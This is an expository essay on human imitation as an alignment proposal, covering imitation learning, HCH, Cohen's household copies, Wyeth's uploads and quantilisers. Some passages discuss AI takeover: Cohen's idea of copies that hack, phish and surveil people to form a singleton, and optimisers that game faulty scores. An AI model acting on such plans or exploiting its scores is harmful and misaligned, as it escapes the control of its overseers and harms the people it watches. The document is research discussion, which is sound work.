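# Human-imitating AI as an alignment proposal, and what results about an unbuilt system establish

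## Imitation, alignment and results of the form "if we could build it"

Human imitation is a proposal in AI safety research for building capable AI systems that people can trust. Designers would have a machine do whatever a particular person would do in its place, rather than give it a goal to pursue. The simplest argument for the proposal is that some people are trustworthy enough for a given job, and a perfect imitation of such a person would be too, because it would do what the person would do in every situation. Nobody can yet show that any machine is such an imitation, so much of the work on the proposal concerns what would follow if one were.

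### An assistant that answers Joan's mail

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) states the problem for an agent that receives an observation and takes an action at each step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns the history, everything that has happened so far, into probabilities for the next action. The paper defines a solution to the alignment problem as a policy that produces behaviour in line with the user's intentions.

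Suppose that Joan answers customers' mail for a company that rents out photocopiers. The company trains an assistant on five years of her correspondence, with incoming messages as the observations and her replies as the actions. Training a system to copy a person's behaviour in this way is called *imitation learning*, and the person, here Joan, is the *demonstrator*. When a customer in good standing asks to pay a month late, Joan agrees about seven times in ten, for reasons she would have trouble explaining. A perfect imitator also agrees with probability 0.7, rather than always giving the most likely answer. A *human imitator*, in this strict sense, is a system whose outputs have the same probabilities as a given human's in every situation.

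The usual route to such a system is *sequence prediction*. The learner treats the correspondence as one string of messages and replies, and before each reply it assigns probabilities to what Joan will write. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the reply she sent. If Joan agrees with probability 0.7 and the learner assigns probability p to her agreeing, the average penalty is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7, so the learner does best by matching the frequencies of her replies.

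A Bayesian learner reaches the same result by keeping many hypotheses about Joan and multiplying the weight of each by the probability it gave to each of her replies. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and Joan agrees 70% of the time under the first and 30% under the second. After she agrees to four requests out of five, the first outweighs the second by (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1. To turn the predictor into an assistant, the company has it draw a reply from its predictions and send it.

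These definitions allow an exact version of the simplest argument. Write π for a policy and μ for the environment, which here means the customers and everybody else who might write in. The probability of a whole course of events is a product over the steps:

P(course of events) = ∏ₜ π(replyₜ | history) × μ(next messageₜ | history, replyₜ)

If the assistant's π equals Joan's for every history, each factor is the same whether Joan or the assistant is writing, and so is the probability of every event that can be described in terms of the correspondence. For example, if a rival firm has a one-in-a-million chance of talking Joan out of the customer list over a long exchange, it has the same chance with the assistant. This holds however the customers behave.

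It does need Joan and the assistant to have the same information, and Joan knows things that never reach the mailbox. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much of the early work on imitation, takes up this difficulty in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He imagines the human operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in the machine's own format, while the system learns to predict her behaviour from its own inputs. This is a sensible repair, but the system still lacks some of the information behind her decisions. If Joan says yes to the customers whom a colleague in accounts vouched for over lunch, the assistant will say yes just as often, but to the wrong customers. The company could avoid this by having Joan work from the mailbox alone while it collects the data.

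The condition is demanding mainly because it must hold "for every history". Joan's five years of mail contain no letter announcing that her employer is bankrupt, and none from a customer who has worked out that he is writing to a machine. Such messages are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the situations from which the system learned. Many different policies fit Joan's ordinary mail equally well and differ only in how they handle these messages. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) retell an old parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The network was sorting the pictures by brightness. Joan's assistant might similarly learn that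 she agrees to polite requests, when she actually decides by the customer's payment record, and nobody would notice the error until a polite fraudster wrote in.

An imitator can also bring unfamiliar situations on itself. One odd reply draws an odd answer, and the exchange goes in a direction that Joan's exchanges never took. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client after a blunder, and no simulation would anticipate everything clients might want. Training in one phase and deploying in another assumes that this difficulty doesn't arise.

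### Why imitation looked attractive

The obvious alternative to imitating humans is to specify what the system should achieve and let it find the best way to do so. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using a system that plans how to cure Parkinson's disease. Its operators might accept a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that worked fast and damaged the biosphere. Naive attempts to formalize this difference as an objective usually reward something that nobody intended, and the problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they get better at finding loopholes.

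The photocopier company would have the same problem on a small scale. If it rewarded the assistant for the number of complaints closed in a day, the quickest method would be to promise everyone a refund. If it then penalised refunds, the quickest method would be to close the complaints unread. With imitation, nobody has to define good customer service, because Joan's replies already show it, to the extent that she practises it. The training still has an objective, accurate prediction, but a programmer can write that down exactly, and values enter through the choice of Joan as the person to imitate.

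The other attraction of imitation is that it seems to rule out some dangerous behaviour. Christiano writes that the system "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plan to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from the original. The claim about extinction seems to me stronger than the claim about control. Nobody has ever had the opportunities that a fast, widely copied machine might have, so the fact that nobody has taken control is weak evidence about what people would do with such opportunities.

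Imitation is also common in ordinary engineering. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, observed that object recognition systems copy human labellers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He worried that these methods might stop working when scaled up, and that developers would then replace them or add something else. Leike and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Learning from demonstrations requires a demonstrator who already knows how to do the task well, and it typically does not lead to performance far above the demonstrator's.

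An assistant that imitates Joan will therefore be about as capable as Joan. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen (2019) suggested getting more capability from speed and numbers, since imitations could run much faster than human thought and there could be very many of them. Such a group would be powerful, but the imitation of Joan would be working among thousands of other sped-up imitations, and nobody has ever observed Joan in that situation.

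### Conditional safety results

A *conditional safety result* is an argument or theorem that a system would be safe if it had a stated property, with no method for giving it that property. The "if" part is the *antecedent*; here it is that a sufficiently faithful imitator exists. The product formula for Joan's correspondence gives a very small result of this kind. It takes a few lines to prove, and it is no help at all to an engineer. The worth of such a result depends on three questions:

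1. Does safety follow from the antecedent?
2. Does it survive small departures from the antecedent?
3. Can anyone meet the antecedent?

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. One of them is whether perfect imitation makes the assistant safe. The formula gives the assistant Joan's probabilities, and so it also reproduces her faults. If she would hand over the customer list when her mortgage was overdue, an exact imitation would do so when it received the corresponding messages. Commenters on *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the more general worry that humans are not reliably safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them are not either. Perfect imitation shows only that the assistant would be as safe as the person in the same position, and someone still has to show that the person is safe.

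Small departures can compound over a long exchange. Let ε be the chance, per reply, that the assistant departs from Joan in the situations that arise while Joan herself is writing. Over T replies, the chance of at least one departure is at most Tε. After the first departure, the assistant is in an unfamiliar situation and might get all the remaining replies wrong, so the expected number of wrong replies can reach T²ε. Cohen and colleagues credit this quadratic bound to Ross and Bagnell, who in 2010 also described a training method that reduces it to Tε where mistakes are approximately recoverable.

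With an error rate of one in a thousand over an exchange of fifty replies, the imitator has up to a 5% chance of going astray and gives up to 2.5 wrong replies on average. A photocopier company could accept those figures. But the guaranteed limit on the chance of the customer list going out has risen from one in a million to roughly one in twenty, because the error bound doesn't rule out the list going out whenever the imitator goes astray. An imitator can therefore be accurate on average without any useful guarantee against rare disasters. Cohen and colleagues published a theorem in 2022 that addresses this gap for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help.

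Christiano gives a different example, in which the closest available imitation is useless. A human stacks blocks successfully in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the human does. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the robot's behaviour is from the human's, is ln 20, or about 3, if the robot fails every time. It is infinite if the robot ever succeeds, because the human never stacks the blocks that slowly, so by this measure the robot imitates the human best by always failing.

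In the discussion of his 2019 post, Cohen replied that a good approximation to ideal prediction would learn to do everything a human does that it is able to learn. This is somewhat persuasive for written work, since the assistant can type anything that Joan can type. It is less persuasive when the assistant lacks a skill that Joan's writing relies on. For example, a system that cannot reconcile an invoice can still produce Joan's confident report that she has reconciled it.

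Cohen's 2019 proposal assumed unlimited computation and a *model class* (the set of hypotheses about the demonstrator that the learner can consider) that contains the truth. He said a real system would have to use heuristics and approximations. One commenter objected that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much smaller target than human-level AI and needs more specialised data, so other kinds of dangerous systems might well be built first. Cohen answered that an AI able to take over the world would also have to model human strategic reasoning, which makes the two tasks about equally hard. He granted that the objection holds for something like chess, where a player need not model people in detail. The disagreement matters because Cohen wanted the imitations to prevent others from building unfriendly AI, which they could not do if it were built before them.

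### From 2012 to the revival of 2025

Christiano wrote most of the early literature. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tried to define a goal for an AI indirectly, through the conclusions that human deliberation would reach, and claimed only that this goal did not obviously lead to terrible consequences. By 2016 he had written a series of posts on copying people, including one on HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a human answers questions with the help of perfect imitations of herself. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he judged direct imitation seriously flawed but worth some effort to repair. Also in 2016, Taylor and colleagues listed "robust human imitation" among their eight research topics. Cohen's proposal followed in 2019 and the theorem in 2022. Grilo's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024) circulated a draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper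 on a forum, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in November 2025. By then the subject had practical relevance, because companies were building their products on predictors of human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) described all the leading language models as reward-seeking agents that training holds close to a purely predictive "base policy". Cole Wyeth's *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* has since argued for returning to imitation itself, on the grounds that a faithful simulation of a human could run faster as hardware improved, giving its owners a superhuman alignment researcher they had reason to trust.

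## Proposals to copy a person's behaviour or mind

Proposals to imitate people differ in what they copy, and the difference matters most in situations the person never faced. Suppose Joan's employer goes bankrupt, and a customer writes to ask whether he should keep paying rent on his photocopier. None of her old mail covers this question.

An assistant that copies Joan's outward behaviour has to extrapolate from her old replies. It might offer the customer a payment plan, because she usually did that when money was short and nothing in the training data counts against it. An *emulation*, or *upload*, is a program that reproduces the working of her brain. It would read the letter with Joan's memories and habits of thought, so it should do what she would do, even though she has never done it before. A *quantiliser* ranks the actions Joan might take by some score and picks at random from the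 top. If a predictor of her mail supplies those actions, the quantiliser has the same problem with the letter as the copying assistant, and it also needs a score that still makes sense when the company is bankrupt.

### Christiano's copycat

Christiano's *copycat* is an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, he answers some objections he considers less serious before making his own case against copycats. One is that people are bad at many jobs that machines do well. Robotic control systems already perform tasks that a person with a joystick would find very difficult, so a copy of the person would be clumsy. His remedy is to copy a person who has help from an AI. One AI learns basic motions, a person uses it to carry out a complex task, and another AI learns from the record of her work to string the motions together. Another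 objection is that predicting people is a roundabout way to solve the problems they are solving. Christiano replies that a predictor can contain other kinds of algorithm. If someone is planning a delivery route, for example, a route planner will help predict their plan.

Christiano's main objection is an example in which a robot imitates a human stacking blocks. The robot can copy her failures, which make up 5% of her trials, but it can't match her speed when she succeeds. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot does best by failing every time. This is clearly right if the aim is to do the same thing as the human as often as possible, since a robot that always fails matches her in 5% of trials and one that fails half the time matches her in 2.5%. It is less clear if the aim is to be hard to tell apart from her. Suppose a judge watches one trial,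 which is equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and guesses whose it is. The judge's best guess is right 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and just as often if the robot fails in 5% of trials and stacks the blocks slowly in the rest. This measure therefore rates the useless robot and the useful one equally.

A better measure of similarity therefore helps only a little. The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the human never does that, so the robot cannot learn from her behaviour that succeeding slowly is better than copying her failures perfectly. Somebody has to tell it that the goal is to stack the blocks. Christiano suggested bringing back maximisation, either by inferring the human's goal and pursuing it or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Both options give up some of the simplicity that made copying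 attractive. His remedy for clumsy operators, which is to give them more help, also makes the problem worse, because it raises their performance further above what the learner can match. Christiano later said that his main motive for the essay was this case, in which the learner imitates a person with a lot of AI help.

### Cohen's households

Cohen's 2019 proposal was to copy a household. A group of people live in a house with a computer, which shows them pictures, videos and sound recordings and lets them respond at the keyboard. Their keystrokes are the actions, and everything between keystrokes is the observation. They take turns, so whoever is typing is rested, and an accurate copy would behave like a rested person. After enough rounds, the learner selects and freezes the most probable policy from a set that includes the true one. The frozen policy is quick to run because the learner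 no longer has to track the other hypotheses. Cohen later extended the scheme to many households by putting an identifying number in front of each household's observations. The learner can then use data from all the households, and the operators choose which one to imitate by supplying its number.

Cohen asked whether enough copies, running much faster than people, could form a *singleton* (a single power with no effective rival), or at least police the world well enough to stop anybody building an unfriendly AI. He imagined them monitoring computers and individuals, writing code, hacking, phishing, earning money and managing one another. He was fairly sure that seven billion copies would be enough, since each could watch one person. He thought that discussion might bring the figure down to a thousand, or even to ten if ten copies could earn the money to buy computers for more, but he said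 he was not yet prepared to defend a low figure.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety and philosophy, questioned the plan at length, mostly because of the resources it would require. He argued that a faithful imitation of a human is hard to find because of how developers build powerful systems. In his view, they run a crude search, such as gradient descent, over a great deal of data until it produces a cleverer algorithm. Dai argued that this search can produce a dangerous agent just by finding an algorithm that then learns about people by itself, but to produce a human imitator it has to find the person directly. Cohen replied that a general predictor of sequences is as simple as a general agent, so developers could find the predictor first and then train it on people. Later practice supports Cohen on this point, since the reward-seeking language models that he and his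 colleagues discuss in their 2025 paper began as text predictors.

Dai then asked how anyone would know that such a convoluted predictor handled unfamiliar situations as the person would. Cohen agreed that nobody should use a predictor made by adjusting a black box until it seemed to work. He thought supervised learning was less messy, because only the predictions affect the world and they have to stay close to the truth. That answer is reasonable for ordinary mail, but it doesn't help with the bankruptcy letter, for which the learner has no record of the truth.

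Dai and Cohen also disagreed about how much detail each kind of system needs. An agent can model people roughly wherever a rough model will do, but Dai expected an imitator to spend effort on irrelevant quirks, such as which pictures remind a person of her childhood. Cohen answered that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they will actually be in, while an agent that compares plans also has to predict what people would do under the plans it rejects. Dai's more worrying point was that an imitator must model human values accurately to be safe, while a dangerous agent only needs to know that people would probably oppose it. Cohen replied that a small error about a person's values would not turn her into somebody indifferent to human life. This is plausible, but it addresses whether a poor copy would be catastrophic, and Dai was asking which system people would build first.

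Cohen agreed that an agent would be better at phishing than a copy of a human phisher, because the copy has to model a person who is modelling a victim, while the agent can model the victim directly. He explained that his plan assumed a careful team with more computing power than any reckless one. The careful team needed to get useful copies before the reckless team got an agent able to take over the world. Dai pointed out that the reckless team could first build agents for jobs that require little understanding of people, sell the agents' work and buy more computers. Cohen accepted this, which weakened his plan because it depended on the careful team keeping its lead.

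Dai also doubted that the copies could establish their new order without starting a war. Cohen guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. He expected the copies to stay under control because the operators could watch everything they did and reward them at almost no cost. Dai replied that such a system might corrupt the real people running it. He still thought the proposal might belong in a portfolio of approaches, since he was pessimistic about all the others too.

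### Wyeth's uploads

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) begins with an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can in principle be closely aligned with a less intelligent one, since somebody could scan a human brain and run a faster emulation of it. Wyeth says he would not exploit his own emulation, and he does not think he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation. Both would still want to protect the same family and friends.

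This is a proof only in a loose sense. It assumes a scan that nobody can yet make, and the evidence about how the copy would behave is one person's prediction about himself. The copy would also be aligned with the person whose brain was scanned, who may not be the person running it. If the photocopier company ran an emulation of Joan, the emulation would work very fast, but it would want what Joan wants, which might include working somewhere else.

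Wyeth separates the claim that an emulation would be good enough from the claim that nothing else would be:

- *Weak upload sufficiency*: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- *Strong upload sufficiency*: near-perfect alignment between an original and her emulation is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts purely on the desires she had before the upload.
- *Weak upload necessity*: in practice, anybody who wants to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's aims will find it very hard to do so without putting an emulation of her at its core, whether openly or not.
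- *Strong upload necessity*: only an emulation could be perfectly aligned with the person it succeeds.

He is confident of weak sufficiency and thinks that strong sufficiency roughly holds for some people but not all. He finds strong necessity reasonably plausible, perhaps for nearly everybody. To illustrate weak necessity, he considers a machine that learns what its user wants by watching her and then acts on her behalf. If it succeeded across a wide range of tasks, he expects its model of her would be detailed enough to amount to an emulation.

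Weak sufficiency would give Joan some protection, since an emulation that cared about her even slightly would not want her dead. It might not protect her customers, and the emulation might change. Wyeth expects that, without countermeasures, an emulation would drift away from its original, so that strong sufficiency would decay into weak sufficiency or worse. This would happen sooner in a faster emulation, since at a hundred times human speed, ten years of experience pass in about five weeks. One commenter said that his values had changed in ten years, and Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. Another commenter worried about faithful copies of amoral executives and religious zealots. Wyeth would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everybody, and rely on the decent ones to restrain the others, as people do now.

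Wyeth's case that uploading is necessary is weaker. It rests partly on his never having seen another convincing alignment plan, which is not much evidence in a young field. He also argues that a person's values are about as complex as her mind and refer to herself, so working out what she values more or less requires running her mind. A commenter objected that this depends on a disputed position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Wyeth answered that his plan does not need it, which seems right, because a person can build an emulation without believing that no other approach can work.

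Without a brain scanner, the emulation has to be learned, and ordinary imitation learning is harder than simulating a person. A program that simulates Joan can produce one of her possible replies in a single run, but training the learner requires the probability of the reply she actually sent. If that probability was one in a million, a simulator would have to run about a million times to produce the reply once. Wyeth takes this point from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares the predictor to an alien actress who must be smarter than the person she plays. The difficulty disappears if the person is deterministic, because a single run then gives both her reply and its probability.

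Wyeth therefore proposes to give the learner rich recordings of the person's brain activity, which would make her next action much easier to predict. If the recordings were completely up to date, the learner could detect that Joan had decided to press a key without learning anything about how she decides. So the designers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, perhaps a tenth of a second old at first and a minute old later, so that the learner had to reproduce more of the thinking in between. Wyeth would also train the system from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that it would be unlikely to start out much smarter than the person.

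Wyeth concedes that the biggest obstacle is the influence of the outside world on the person. The data must *screen off* everything outside her, meaning that the learner can predict her without predicting anything else. If a colleague might walk in and change Joan's mind, the learner has to predict the colleague too, and ends up modelling the office as well as Joan. Preventing this would take a very carefully constructed environment, and Wyeth does not know how difficult that would be. Using older recordings makes it harder, because a minute leaves much more time for interruptions than a tenth of a second. He suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks is unsafe by default even in a controlled environment, because of the hidden optimisers discussed in a later section.

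### Sampling from the better end of human behaviour

A quantiliser is meant to do better than the person while staying close to what she might do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designers choose a score and a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimiser that can choose only among things the human might do.

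The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. If the base distribution gives an action the probability D(a), the quantiliser's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

∑ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) ∑ D(a) c(a)

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under imitation. Suppose that there is one chance in a million that Joan responds to a rival's offer by handing over the customer list. A 0.1-quantiliser hands it over with a probability of at most one in 100,000, even if a badly chosen score ranks that action first. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the score. The limit also covers the possibility that the quantiliser raises its score by handing its job to an unrestricted optimiser, provided that people in the base distribution would very rarely do so.

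Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when this guarantee is useful by dividing true performance into the score the designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. The guarantee requires an upper limit on how good the hidden part can be. Without one, Joan's ordinary behaviour might include very harmful actions offset by very beneficial ones, and the quantiliser might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. In that case, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

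Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. A car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being far to the right, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Optimisers exploited the faulty scores in all three tasks and did worse than quantilisers. But quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may have contributed, since the best hundredth of Carey's 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

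Long exchanges weaken the guarantee. If the quantiliser picks each reply from Joan's top tenth, a particular course of six replies can become 10⁶ times as likely as it was with Joan. If losing the customer list takes six replies, its one-in-a-million chance could then become a certainty. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. The company could instead rank whole ways of conducting the correspondence and choose once from the top tenth, which restores the limit of a tenfold increase. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops quantilising for sequences of decisions in settings with a finite number of states, and gives an efficient algorithm for it.

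If the base distribution comes from a predictor of Joan's mail, the guarantee compares the quantiliser with the predictor, not with Joan. Cohen and colleagues identified the resulting danger in their 2025 paper on agents that must stay close to a learned base policy. A predictor that is unsure how Joan would answer the bankruptcy letter has to give some probability to replies she would never send, and an agent seeking reward can exploit these. But if the predictor is very good and Joan would almost certainly send one particular reply, her top tenth consists of that reply, and quantilising gains nothing.

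### The capability ceiling

A faithful copy does what its source can do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this for a learner that copies several people. Suppose that k people supply the answers, with each question going to one of them at random. If the learner reproduces the resulting mixture exactly, its average score is

R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

and an average cannot exceed its largest member. With one person, the learner's score is simply hers.

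A learner can get past this limit by giving up exact imitation. *Low-temperature sampling* shifts probability towards the learner's most likely answers, which works like a majority vote. If three clerks each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on chess games between people rated below a set level. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its data.

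The same method can remove random slips from a copy of one person, but it also removes variation that was not a slip. For example, an assistant that always gave Joan's most likely answer would let every customer in good standing pay late, instead of about seven in ten. Such an assistant would no longer be a human imitator in the strict sense, and the simple safety argument from equal probabilities would not apply to it.

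Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two further ways in which a model of many people can outperform each of them. It can draw on whoever knows the subject, if lawyers write more about law than other people do, and it can combine facts that no single person knew together. They also tested voting by training a small language model on statements about fictional people and places. With a hundred simulated experts who each had 20% of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. All these gains require a varied group of sources, so they do little for a proposal that depends on trusting one carefully chosen person. Leike and colleagues avoid the ceiling differently, by training an agent on people's evaluations of its results. They assume that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing one.

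Faithful copies of one person can achieve more than that person only through speed, numbers or organisation. Speed helps with work the person could finish given enough time, but fast copies soon work too fast for the people who supply the data. In a later version of Cohen's scheme, real people step in when the system is unsure, but they might have time to review only the last hundred or so actions. Dai worked out that a perfect copy would then behave like a person with amnesia who relies on notes. Cohen agreed, and withdrew his suggestion that the copies could learn new skills from a textbook. Wyeth wants a learner that also copies how the person learns, and says this requires a theory nobody has yet. He expects emulations to use extra computing power less efficiently than the reward-trained models companies already build, which would put the emulations' owners at a disadvantage.

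Many copies can attempt the same problem, but somebody has to choose among the attempts, and the choice carries a risk like the quantiliser's. If the company has a hundred copies of Joan draft a reply and sends the one with the highest score, a given bad reply can be up to a hundred times as likely as it was with Joan. Organising the copies may help more, because they can divide a problem that none of them could solve alone. Cohen wanted a flexible hierarchy, in which copies acting as managers could move resources between tasks and change how the others communicated. Christiano's HCH uses a fixed tree, in which each copy puts smaller questions to the copies below it.

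## Idealised humans as a standard of good judgement

A tree of copies of Joan might answer questions that no single copy could. But the photocopier company has no record of Joan's own answers to such questions, so it cannot check the tree's answers against hers. Somebody first has to define a right answer. Several proposals define it as whatever an *idealised human* would conclude, meaning a hypothetical person specified by the proposal, perhaps with unlimited time, copies or helpers.

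### Considered judgement

The answer to a hard question usually depends on the answers to many others. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano gives the example of how long a flight will take, which depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew. The crew's competence depends in turn on each member. He therefore imagines a person who spends a few days on a question with all the usual tools, including writing programs, running experiments and talking to friends. She also has an oracle that immediately reports her own *considered judgement* about any other question, meaning the answer she would have reached if she had started with that question under the same conditions.

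This is circular, but Christiano makes it exact. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte, and a function J takes a question and returns an answer, possibly at random. Write Rᴶ(Q) for the answer the person gives to Q when she can call J as often as she likes. J is her considered judgement if

J(Q) = Rᴶ(Q) for every question Q

so that further thought with J's help would leave the answers as they were. Such a J always exists. The possible versions of J form a space with finitely many dimensions, and the person's probabilities change smoothly with J's because she can only call J so many times in a few days. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one J solves the equation. J has to be allowed to answer at random for this to work. If the person is stubborn and always contradicts the oracle on some yes-or-no question, no definite answer is stable, but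 a J that says yes half the time is.

Under this definition, a person's considered judgement about chess can be perfect even if she is a poor player. Asked whether White, who is to move, can win from a given position, she asks the oracle about every position that White could move to, and answers yes if White wins from any of them. She handles Black's turns in a similar way, and answers directly when she sees checkmate. By induction, her considered judgement is correct for every position, provided she notices that games can go round in circles, since otherwise a loop could receive any value. The same method lets her find the best of many proposals if she can reliably tell which of two is better. She cannot use it to learn the mass of Mars if she has no evidence about it. Christiano thinks this hardly matters for a machine that asks what to do, because the right answer may be to run an experiment.

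Christiano also sketched how to build J from a very good predictor. The machine keeps a log of questions and answers. It nearly always returns its prediction of what the person would say, but one time in a hundred she answers a training question herself, with J's help, and her answer goes into the log. If the predictions are perfect, J satisfies the equation. In his first version the training questions were random files, almost all of them gibberish, so a predictor could be right 99.999% of the time and wrong about every question that made sense. The person would also suspect a trick if she flipped 100,000 coins and they spelled out a question about scientific method, and Christiano says her response would be hard to predict and practically impossible to test. He repaired the scheme by having the predictor generate training questions like the ones J receives.

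### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano gave the idea a simpler form in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which he first posted in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is recursive too, since HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In symbols, HCH is a solution of J = Rᴶ, where R is now one particular person working for a set time. As a commenter pointed out, this makes HCH a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and time limit, and time has to stop for each person while she waits for an answer.

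Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" to show how the tree works. (Ought is a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among many people.) Suppose Joan has fifteen minutes and cannot do long multiplication. She asks three copies of herself for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The copy with 300 × 5019 asks a copy below her for 3 × 5019, receives 15,057 and adds two zeros. The copy with 50 × 5019 asks for 5 × 5019, receives 25,095 and adds one zero. The third copy needs no help. Joan receives 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and adds them to get 1,761,669. None of the six people involved had to do anything difficult.

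This works because each question is easier than the one that prompted it. If Joan passed on every question unchanged, an endless chain of Joans would each wait for the next to answer. She could instead agree with herself to pass on only smaller questions, and to report back when she can't make progress.

A commenter asked Christiano what such a tree could do with ten levels, ten questions per person and a day for each person to think. That is about 1.1 billion copies and three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass around references to stored material, but he said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. This is a serious difficulty, because every copy starts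 out equally ignorant and has only a day to learn, however much work the other copies do.

Christiano's original definition is now known as *weak HCH*. Each copy receives a question, returns an answer and disappears, so the question has to contain everything she needs to know. In *strong HCH*, messages can also contain pointers, which are labels for data or for other copies. Joan can pass on a pointer to a million-line customer list without reading it. She can also go back to a copy that has already answered and ask what the answer was based on. Ought points out that such follow-up questions are difficult to arrange with real workers, because nobody can restore a person to the state she was in an hour ago. A different worker has to continue from the written notes, without anything the previous worker left out of them.

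HCH is an unreachable ideal, so Christiano defined buildable versions. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reward-seeking learner A, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when it tries to get the best evaluation from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. Neither can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano thought max-HCHᴬ could probably match its algorithm and HCHᴾ probably could not. He also saw a conflict between capability and safety, since a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve her interests. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) develops a related training method, *iterated amplification*, which builds a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones.

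### More than one consistent answer

The equation J = Rᴶ can have several solutions, some of them bad. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A tree in which everybody gives this answer is consistent. Christiano agreed that the definition does not single out one solution unless the chain of questions eventually ends, and said that he would not count on a method magically finding the good one.

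The trouble can arise without any brainwashing. Suppose the true answer to some question is yes. One time in ten, Joan works it out for herself and gets it right. Otherwise she asks the machine three times and goes with the majority. If the machine says yes with probability x, Joan says yes with probability

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.9(3x² − 2x³)

HCH requires f(x) = x, where x is the probability that the machine is right. The solutions are x = 1, x = 1/3 and x = 1/6, so the machine could always be right or could be wrong five times out of six, even though Joan never makes a mistake when she thinks for herself.

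A tree with a fixed number of levels has only one solution, because the copies at the bottom answer without help and everything above depends on them. That solution can still be poor. Suppose the bottom copies guess whenever they cannot work out the answer. If they guess yes half the time, they are right 55% of the time, and the answers improve at every level above them. If a common prejudice leads them to guess yes only one time in five, they are right 28% of the time. The answers then get worse at each level until only about 17% are right, so consulting a deep tree would be worse than asking Joan.

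The bad solutions disappear if Joan works out the answer for herself more than one time in nine. This fits Christiano's comparison with computing on unreliable hardware, where the question is whether error correction removes mistakes faster than it introduces them. He is optimistic because the people in the tree can examine their own reasoning in as much detail as they like. He adds that if no amount of scrutiny could catch the bad answers, it would be better to allow only questions that bottom out. That precaution is not sufficient by itself, because the tree with prejudiced copies bottoms out and still makes Joan's answers worse.

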